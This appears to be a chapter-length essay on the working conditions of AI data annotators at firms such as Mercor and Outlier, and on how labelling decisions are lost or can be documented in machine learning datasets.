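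Most people don't earn high incomes from this work, despite the high advertised rates. Mercor told reporters that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Bloomberg reported that it pays out more than $1.5 million a day. That averages roughly $250 to $350 per person per week, depending on whether the company pays out five or seven days a week. At $45 an hour, that is six to eight hours of work. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different months, but it fits the interviewees' complaints that work was scarce. A few earned much more, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month.

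Projects can also end without warning. A freelance journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya joined Mercor after seeing an advertisement for copywriting from $45 an hour. An AI interviewed her on camera. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good, but the project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired and dismissed the screenwriter Ruth Fowler on seven projects, according to an article of hers that Longreads excerpted. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

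The stops and starts come partly from how developers train models. A developer might discover that its model is weak at chemistry and order a batch of examples from a recruiter, who finds chemists to write them. When the batch is finished, the developer trains on it and waits to see the effect, leaving the chemists with nothing to do. The developer may then want a different kind of example that takes longer to write. The recruiter has already quoted a price, so it has to cut the hourly rate or the time allowed to keep its margin. A senior employee of one data company told Dzieza that the developers kept the recruiters "in the dark" too.

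In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. It soon invited them to do the same job under a new name for $16 an hour, which is 24% less and below California's minimum wage for employees. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not recruit in states with a minimum wage above $16, but that people there who were already on the project could continue at the new rate.

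A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that the company offers project-based contract work that can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints arose because people expected a full-time job. That describes the contract fairly, but workers have filed three class actions accusing the company of treating them as contractors while controlling them like employees. Scale AI faces similar cases, including one by a man who says the company promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it. These are allegations, and some of the cases may end in settlements that leave the facts undecided.

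### Timers and secrecy

Mercor requires time-tracking software because clients who buy expert work by the hour can't easily tell whether the expert spent those hours working. According to *The Newest Gig Economy* (The Lowdown Blog, 2026), which reproduces a Wall Street Journal report, the company says the software confirms that people are working during the hours they bill and aren't using AI to judge AI. Some workers have been caught using AI this way, and in those cases the client pays for human knowledge but gets a model's output.

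Dzieza's interviewees used a program called Insightful, which monitored everything they did on their computers. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive, and a few minutes without typing triggered a message asking whether the person had been working. This is a poor way to measure thinking, because a lawyer who reads a contract for ten minutes before writing one sentence may be doing the most valuable part of the job. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris started turning the software off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid whenever he exceeded the target time, because he had seen colleagues disappear after admitting they were slow. Mercor's records would then have understated how long his tasks took, and a manager who relied on them might have set an even shorter target for the next project.

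Outlier used a timer from another company, Hubstaff, which workers could pause to go to the toilet. Those who exceeded the allotted time could often continue at a lower rate. On some projects, workers who had not finished when the extra time ran out received nothing. A teacher with a PhD described spending two hours correcting a document, then running out of time because the teacher could not find one problem the system had flagged.

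Workers on these projects often don't know whose model they are training. Managers call the developer "the client" and give the project a code name. Under one Mercor agreement, people could describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise to improve models for a leading AI company. Confidentiality has legitimate uses, since a competitor could learn a developer's plans from its orders, and a leaked test question might end up in the training data of the model it is meant to test. But it also keeps annotators from asking what a label is for. Annotators in Sofia were in a similar position when they outlined damage on cars without knowing why.

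Secrecy also weakens workers' bargaining position. Someone who has spent two years writing rubrics in tax law can't show them to a future employer or name the client. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that developers benefit from this secrecy because workers can't charge for experience they can't prove.

### Training a replacement

In the American survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Many of the professionals had already lost work to AI. Chris drafted episodes of a reality television show until its producers began using ChatGPT instead.

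The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes four journalists. Khaleda Khan in Canada and Darius Osborne in the United States earned more by training AI than they could from journalism, and used the stability to support themselves. Bisma Farooq in India and Bettina Blass in Germany usually earned less. Khan corrected the chatbot Grok for xAI and wondered whether she was helping to create something that would replace her. She lost the job after six months when xAI did not renew her contract.

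Training work can become obsolete faster than the profession behind it. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to write three or four rubrics a week for questions that the models got wrong. By late 2025, he was lucky to find one such question a week, because the models could find the right papers on even obscure languages. The project ended, and he had been without work for five months when Dzieza spoke to him. The developer no longer needed him to find its model's mistakes, though it had not necessarily replaced any linguists.

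### What workers value

Many annotators need the money badly, but they also have other reasons for doing this work. Respondents to the American survey liked working from home at hours they chose, and many wanted to stay if the pay and conditions improved. About a third had a disability. One rater had left a campus job after catching Covid three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and could now earn a living without that risk. Others arranged tasks around caring for small children. Workers also valued the friends they made online and the chance to use a skill, such as checking facts or spotting a clumsy sentence.

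Flexibility means less when tasks are scarce. Tasneem, a South African who works for the platform Mindrift, told the Pulitzer Center that she spends much of her day refreshing her screen. When managers announced a project called "Elephant", workers had to post an elephant emoji to show interest, and only the quickest got in. Workers in this position can technically choose their hours, but they have to be at their computers whenever a job might appear. Even so, one woman said "I know that I'm free" after describing all these difficulties to the researcher Mira Wallis.

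When asked which benefits they would like, 63% of the American respondents chose paid time to recover from disturbing or tiring work, 51% chose better health insurance, and 35% chose the right to opt out of sensitive content. An employer could provide all three and still let people work from home.

### How these conditions may affect the labels

There is good evidence that some payment rules reward haste. Telus raters have a time limit for each task, and one said that reviewing a YouTube video might earn five minutes' pay even if the video lasted three hours. At $14 an hour, five minutes' pay is $1.17. A rater who watches for ten minutes to be more certain effectively earns $7 an hour, and one who watches all three hours earns about 39 cents an hour.

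In the American survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of them thought it was often too short for accurate work. Over 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them to someone else for this reason. Passing on a doubtful record can be the right decision if the next person has more time or knowledge. If everyone works to the same limit, annotators will keep passing on the hardest records until someone is willing to guess.

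Workers also reported doing tasks without adequate training. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say 87% "regularly" receive such tasks, but this appears to include people who receive them only about once a month. About 46% received them at least several times a week. A rater in Texas said she had to be 97% accurate with instructions that did not cover many of the answers she saw.

Nobody has shown how much these working conditions reduce the quality of labels. UCLA Anderson Review raises the possibility that mistreating workers damages the algorithms they help to train. This is plausible, but the surveys asked workers about accuracy without checking any labels. Better pay might not fix the problem. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues on emissions tables, a bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect, but the participants were doing a short online study and did not risk losing their income.

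Fear of rejection may do more damage than low pay, because it can push everyone's labels in the same direction. A reviewer with no expertise in business marked down an answer from a former Outlier worker who had such expertise. Managers advised the worker to raise their average by submitting more good answers instead of appealing. An expert who follows this advice will soon learn to give the answers reviewers accept. The rejection rate then falls, and the manager may conclude that quality has improved.

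Payment that depends on the result tempts workers to misreport it. On one Outlier project, workers had two hours to make a model produce a forbidden or faulty answer, and received nothing if they failed. A tired worker with ten minutes left has a strong financial reason to count a borderline answer as a model failure. Labels from such a project could make the model look less safe than it is. Paying for the two hours regardless of the result would remove the temptation, but the client would then need another way to check that people were trying.

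The pressure can also bring AI into data that clients buy for its human expertise. A retail specialist interviewed by Dzieza had to invent tasks that a model would fail. Her target time fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked chatbots how to make the question harder, then asked another to make it sound more human. This is one person's account, but the shorter deadlines seem to have provoked almost exactly the behaviour that the software was meant to prevent.

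Annotators' silence about doubtful cases is the hardest effect to measure because the labels don't show it. An annotator who thinks a rule is wrong must spend unpaid time writing to a manager, and may have seen people lose their accounts without explanation. Most would probably just apply the rule. Instructions can also discourage annotators from raising doubts. Google used to encourage raters of specialised AI answers to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began telling them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical training may now assess the grammar and tone of an answer about drug doses. Unless the record notes which parts the rater skipped, it can look as if someone checked the whole answer.

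A company could test much of this fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign some annotators to a strict timer and pay others for all the time they need, and let half of each group flag doubtful records without losing money. Independent experts would then check a sample of the labels. If the more generous terms cut errors from 10% to 6% and raised the cost of each label by a quarter, the client could decide whether the improvement was worth the extra cost. At present, clients who choose the cheapest supplier mostly have to guess how much quality they give up.

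## How labelling decisions are lost, and how they can be recorded

When annotators keep quiet about a doubtful case, the labels don't record their doubt. Doubts that people do raise, and decisions they argue over for weeks, mostly disappear from the dataset too. Muller and Strohmayer explain this with the "forgettance stack", which describes a machine learning project as a series of layers: planning, choosing the data, cleaning, curation, feature engineering, labelling and training the model. The people at each layer concentrate on their own problem and treat whatever they receive from the layer below as fact.

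### One record on its way up the stack

Suppose a hospital clinic wants a model to sort referral letters from family doctors by urgency. One letter concerns a 58-year-old who has visited the family doctor three times about a pain, but it doesn't mention how long the pain has lasted. The patient has had the pain for 30 weeks, but nobody on the project knows this.

| Step | What people do | What the next person receives |
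|---|---|---|
| Planning | The clinic's doctors argue for three labels: "urgent", "soon" and "routine" | The three labels, without the arguments |
| Choosing the data | An engineer takes the electronic letters and leaves out the paper ones | "The data" |
| Cleaning | An analyst fills the gap with 6 weeks, the median of the other letters | 3 visits, 6 weeks of pain |
| Curation | A second analyst deletes all records above 26 weeks as outliers | The same record, which survives because 6 is an ordinary number |
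| Feature engineering | A third analyst divides visits by weeks | 0.5 visits a week |
| Labelling | Two doctors choose "soon" and one chooses "urgent". A manager then drops "soon" because the booking system has only two queues, and the team converts it to "routine" | "Routine" |

The engineer who trains the model receives a row with an age of 58, a visit rate of 0.5 and the label "routine", and all three look equally certain. With the true duration, the rate would have been 0.1, and the second analyst would have deleted the record. None of the three doctors chose "routine". The nurse who uses the model sees even less, perhaps only the suggestion "routine" for a new patient. The nurse cannot find out that the model learned this label partly from patients whom the doctors wanted to see soon.

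Each step was defensible at the time, but the team can't easily reverse it. Suppose the doctors labelled 300 letters "urgent", 400 "soon" and 1,300 "routine", and the team then merged "soon" into "routine". If the clinic later gets a third queue and wants "soon" back, a doctor would have to reread all 1,700 "routine" letters to find the 400, which would take about 57 hours at two minutes a letter. If the team had kept the old labels in a separate column, it could restore them in seconds.

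Programmers hide details too. Someone who calls a ready-made function to sort a list doesn't think about how it works, but can usually open its source code if something goes wrong. Muller and Strohmayer argue that much of the forgetting in data science is irreversible in practice. The analyst in the example filled a gap with a 6, and the next person can't tell it from a 6 that a family doctor wrote.

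Muller and Strohmayer accept that people need to forget some things, since nobody could design a feature while reconsidering every missing value. The harm starts when people forget that they have forgotten something. Project plans contribute to this by listing conclusions without the reasons for them. Data scientists' habits contribute too. They often work in Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with ordinary text. A notebook is an ideal place to explain a change, but Muller and Strohmayer cite an analysis of a million notebooks that found such explanations relatively scarce. Reading the code is a poor substitute, because people try several treatments of the data in one notebook and a colleague may not be able to tell which one they kept.

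Teams also have a financial reason to forget which labels their annotators disputed. If they kept track, they might feel obliged to pay more people to review those items.

The forgettance stack is a conceptual argument that brings together earlier studies, including interviews by Muller's group and the work of Sambasivan and colleagues on data cascades. Muller and Strohmayer argue convincingly that decisions can be lost in this way, but they did not follow a real dataset through the layers or count the lost decisions. They acknowledge that real projects loop back and repeat steps.

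### Silences about labels

The artist Mimi Onuoha describes missing datasets as "blank spots that exist in spaces that are otherwise data-saturated". Muller and Strohmayer call such gaps "data silences" and list 13 kinds, from innocent simplification to the deliberate destruction of records. Several of them can affect labels.

- A syntactic silence occurs when something doesn't fit the permitted format. A scheme with only "male" and "female", for example, has no place for anyone else. Ignoring one record in a thousand may seem harmless, but the records that don't fit often have the same cause, so a team can lose a whole group of people this way.
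- Prescriptive forgetting rests on a supposed agreement that some things are best forgotten. Many projects keep one label per record on this basis and discard the others, although the annotators who were outvoted may never have agreed to it.
- Humiliated silence is pressure not to mention what others consider shameful, and colonial unknowing is the suppression of a subordinate people's knowledge. Muller and Strohmayer suspect milder forms of both when a project drops the labels of annotators whose views differ because of their gender, race or class.
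- Redaction removes information to protect someone, as when a team deletes annotators' names before publishing their labels.

Redaction can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. When the Taliban returned to power in 2021, a translator burned the papers that proved he had worked for the US, although they might have helped him get a visa. On a much smaller scale, a team that deletes annotators' names protects them from blame but can no longer ask them what they meant by their labels.

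Some of these terms are too strong for ordinary labelling. The main example of colonial unknowing is the concealment of deaths at boarding schools for Indigenous children, and a doctor outvoted by colleagues on a scan has suffered nothing comparable. The idea fits better when a client's rule excludes insults that the annotators recognise from their own lives.

In *Data Silences*, Muller later rearranged the list into four groups: inadventent silences, silences as care, repressive silences, and obliviating silences, which deny that something exists. Muller moved syntactic silences from the mild kinds to the repressive group and added "panoptic silence", in which constant surveillance keeps people from speaking. The term seems to fit annotators who work under monitoring software and don't dare to question a rule, although Muller doesn't apply it to them.

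The new version doesn't clearly place the forgettance stack. Muller suggests that the stack may itself be a form of obliviating silence, in the same group as the concealment of colonial crimes, but also calls its effects unintended, which would seem to place it in the first group, for silences without an apparent motive. Motives are also hard to identify in practice. An outsider with only the clinic's dataset can't tell whether the manager dropped "soon" to suit the booking system or to hide long waiting times. The classification is therefore more useful as a list of questions for a team to ask itself than as a way to judge a finished dataset.

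### What published papers leave out

In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger and six students examined a random sample of 200 from about 26,000 machine learning papers published between 2013 and 2018 in medicine, the natural sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. Of these, 141 presented a new classifier, and 103 of those classifiers appeared to depend on human labels. In 39 cases, the paper never said that people had made the labels, so the team had to infer it.

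Only 45 papers seemed to include new human labels. The table shows how many of the 45 lacked each piece of information.

| Information | Papers without it |
|---|---|
| A link to the labelled data | 89% |
| How the labellers trained for the task | 84% |
| Whether several people labelled the same records | 69% |
| What the labellers received for their work | 69% |
| The total number of labellers | 64% |
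| What instructions the labellers had | 49% |
| Who the labellers were | 42% |

Six papers stated that several people had labelled every record. Three of these, about 7% of the papers with new labels, gave a score for how well the annotators agreed. On average, journal articles answered 53% of the applicable questions and conference papers 31%, perhaps because conference papers are shorter and go through only one round of review.

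A missing detail doesn't prove that the researchers skipped the work. In a field with well-known standards, they may follow the standards without mentioning them. The sample is also small. The 42% represents 19 papers, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 57%. The papers are old too, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to research published today.

Geiger's team followed its own advice. At least four people read each paper separately. On the average question, they all agreed on only 48% of the papers, mostly because someone had missed a detail in a long text. They settled disagreements by discussion and looked at them again at least a month later. They published every reader's original answers as well as the final ones, so anyone can see which labels were in doubt.

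When a paper leaves out details of its labelling, later papers that reuse the labels can have the same gap. Of the 103 papers that used human labels, 58 relied entirely on labels from an earlier project. These 58 could reasonably refer readers to the original publication, but if it doesn't explain who did the labelling, readers have no other source.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), by Klie and colleagues, surveyed publications that introduced new datasets. It points out that new projects copy the methods of established ones, so a careful team that publishes no details gives them nothing to follow. The survey did not test whether better management leads to better labels. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite Klie and colleagues for the finding that many papers don't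 describe their annotation process at all. They also reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, and found so few accounts of how teams make their decisions that they interviewed ten researchers. They note that practitioners often find label errors in public datasets but generally don't publish them, so the next user has to find them again.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble with labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These can look the same in the finished data but need different remedies. In the clinic example, the doctor who chose "urgent" may have clicked the wrong button, or may have noticed that the letter was missing the one fact that mattered. More training might help in the first case, and a better referral form in the second. Someone who has only the label "routine" can't tell which remedy to try.

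Published details about where data came from let outsiders catch mistakes. A 2016 paper presented a model that could supposedly distinguish criminals from other people by their faces with very high accuracy. Geiger's team recounts that the critics Bergstrom and West noticed that the criminals' photographs came from prison records and the others from professional networking profiles. People seldom smile in prison photographs but usually do in professional profiles, so the model had probably learned to detect smiles. The critics could hardly have made this argument without knowing where the photographs came from.

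### Keeping a history of each change

Muller and Strohmayer propose that data software keep a history of changes to each record. Muller adds that users should be able to restore earlier versions, and that each entry should include who made the change, when, what they did, why, and what remains uncertain. For the patient in the example, one entry would show that an analyst replaced a blank with the median, and another that a manager merged "soon" into "routine" because of the booking system.

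These notes are cheap to store but take time to write. If a doctor spent 30 seconds explaining each of 2,000 labels, that would add nearly 17 hours. Explaining only the labels on which colleagues disagreed would take two and a half hours if there were 300 of them. Logging changes to the scheme takes even less time, because one note about the merger explains 400 labels. The log would also capture improvised changes, although a team improvising under a deadline is the most likely to skip the note.

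A team that has already collected several labels per record can keep each annotator's labels at almost no extra cost. Disagreement between annotators can help in training and testing, as earlier sections explained. If a team has paid for only one label per record, it would first have to double or triple its labelling budget to collect more.

Some people have good reasons to resist recording labelling decisions. A radiologist may not want a permanent record of a tumour they missed, especially if a lawyer could ask for it. Companies that sell labelled data may worry that clients will prefer a product with no visible disputes. Developers have to write extra code to use the history. Muller and Strohmayer observe that developers find a single dataset more convenient, and less open to question, than several versions that partly contradict each other.

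Annotators have the most to fear from a log of every change, because it also records what each worker did. Muller and Strohmayer therefore want the history to support "transparency but not surveillance". Under their proposal, people could look up their own changes, but colleagues and managers would see only that someone had changed the data. This protects workers but makes it harder to ask the right person for an explanation. A code such as "doctor 2" would help a little in a large firm, but in a team of three everyone would soon know who it meant.

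Muller and Strohmayer also suggest a tool that warns people while they are still working. A user would name a few characteristics to watch, such as disability or home ownership, and the software would count how many people with each characteristic the user had removed so far. They expect the tool to be easy to set up. But it can only count characteristics that are in the data, and privacy rules often require teams to delete those. They present the tool as an idea and don't report a test.

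### Records that annotators can use

A history of changes may help the people who receive a dataset without helping those who label it. In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe two and a half years of work on this problem with the annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia. They drew on 33 interviews, some from the 2019 fieldwork, and held five workshops in autumn 2021 where annotators, managers and a few clients discussed what the firms should record.

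In 2019, the Buenos Aires firm mainly documented its workers' performance, counting their errors and posting the results on a company-wide scoreboard. After the researchers criticised this, the firm created an internal wiki that described each project's tools, instructions and lessons learned. Some clients read the pages and added to them, but the firm's staff did most of the writing. One team leader said they had gone "from not documenting at all to documenting everything". Another wondered whom she was documenting for, and said the teams were now concentrating on what clients wanted to see.

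Many annotators gained little from the effort. Clients often asked the firm to keep information confidential, so managers left out details or restricted access. Some annotators didn't know they were allowed to read about other projects.

The Sofia firm began with a database of its past projects, which only managers and clients could open. It later designed a form that set out the agreed work for each project. Eva said the firm wanted such records partly so that a client could not "come up with a new requirement" later. The form gives the firm evidence when the two sides negotiate who will pay for relabelling, though a client can still change its mind. By late 2021, annotators in Syria did 90% of the firm's projects through a partner organisation, and most of them couldn't read the forms, which were in English.

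At one workshop, three researchers from a Nordic university played the part of the annotators. They were building a harbour safety system that would raise an alarm if someone fell into the water, and the Syrian team had labelled thermal video for it. The researchers wrote down what they thought an annotator would need to know, such as the types of label, the unusual cases and the required precision. The real annotators added two questions that the researchers had not thought of, about how much they would earn and whether the material could harm them or the people shown in it.

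Annotators at both firms asked for a log of changes to each project, with the date, the time and the name of the person who recorded each update. They also wanted to know who the client was and what the data were for. The log would let annotators see who had changed their instructions, whereas the scoreboard showed managers which annotators had made mistakes. The Syrian annotators also wanted each project's pay and team size in writing, because the firm divided the client's payment equally among the team. But they wanted individual earnings kept private.

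The workshops were cheap. The Buenos Aires sessions lasted four hours in all, and paying 17 participants €15 an hour would have cost €1,020. Keeping the records up to date costs more, and Miceli and colleagues advised the firm to share that work more fairly. The firm's managers also limited the discussion by repeatedly declining to invite a client and turning down a session for annotators alone, citing scheduling problems. The Syrian annotators had a session without managers or clients, and used it mainly to talk about earning a living wage. The Buenos Aires annotators may have had similar complaints that they didn't want to raise in front of four managers.

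The project is good evidence of what annotators want to know. But both firms had chosen to cooperate, and the Buenos Aires firm influenced which workers took part. The researchers did not test whether a log of changes improves labels or whether clients would read one.

### Labels that a later fact can overturn

Högberg and colleagues want developers to publish the decisions behind a dataset because they believe that people construct every ground truth. One of their examples is a popular mushroom dataset taken from a field guide. The guide listed the edibility of some species as unknown, but whoever prepared the data counted them as poisonous, and the dataset no longer shows which species were doubtful. This rule is wise for someone picking mushrooms to eat but bad for a researcher who wants to learn which features go with poison, because some of the "poisonous" examples may be harmless.

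A decision can also outlast the reason for it. In the 1990s, researchers shrank the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers were slow. Models trained on MNIST today can still read only images of that size.

Högberg and colleagues recommend making several ground truths for the same task and comparing the results. They expect some readers to object that this is too much work, and reply that the work is necessary. A better reply is that it can take little work if the team has kept its records. The clinic could train one model with "soon" counted as "routine" and another with "soon" counted as "urgent", then count how many patients the two models classify differently. This needs no further work from the doctors unless the old labels are lost, in which case a doctor must first spend 57 hours rereading letters.

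A harder objection is that later facts can prove some labels right or wrong. If a radiologist labels a scan "malignant" and a pathologist finds no cancer in the tissue a surgeon removes, the radiologist was probably mistaken. Högberg and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing out that even a direct measurement depends on human choices, such as which instrument to use and where to put it. That is true, but the temperature of a room is still a fact when somebody has chosen where to hang the thermometer, and a label that people construct can likewise be right or wrong about the world.

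In one example, developers trained a model on public MRI scans without knowing that earlier processing had made the task artificially easy. Its performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans, which revealed the flaw because they had not gone through that processing.

Still, a biopsy is an imperfect check on a radiologist's label. The pathologist's finding is also an expert's label, and the needle can miss the tumour. More importantly, doctors usually order biopsies only for suspicious scans. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The radiologist flags 100 patients, and biopsies find cancer in 50 of them. The radiologist has caught 50 of the 60 cancers, or 83%, but a team that looks only at the biopsies will conclude that the radiologist caught all of them. The other ten patients with cancer are in the dataset as healthy. Following all the patients for several years would reveal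 most of the missed cases, but some cancers will have started after the scan, so somebody has to decide how many years to count.

A later fact may also test only part of a label. A biopsy can help settle whether a tumour is malignant, but not whether the patient belonged under "urgent" or "soon". A second reading can show that a patient's first blood pressure reading was wrong, but no reading can show where doctors should draw the line for high blood pressure. Geiger's team faced this distinction when deciding which labels to count as human. They included a doctor's diagnosis of high blood pressure but left out labels that a script had produced by applying a threshold to the readings, even though a person had chosen the threshold.

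Developers can rarely check every label this way. As Harvey and colleagues point out, a team that already had the true answer for each record wouldn't need annotators. Some errors are obvious without the true answer. For example, a photograph of a tree labelled "strawberry" is wrong even if nobody can name the tree.

Högberg and colleagues are right that developers should record how they made a ground truth, but they overstate the contrast between human construction and objective truth, since many labels mix the two.

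Good records also make it possible to correct labels when new evidence arrives. A team that has deleted all patient identifiers, for example, can't match a later biopsy result to the right scan. The hospital could keep a separate list that links patients to scans and give the developers only the corrected labels. But someone would have to maintain the list for years and protect it from theft, and a hospital may reasonably refuse if the developers can't say who will pay.
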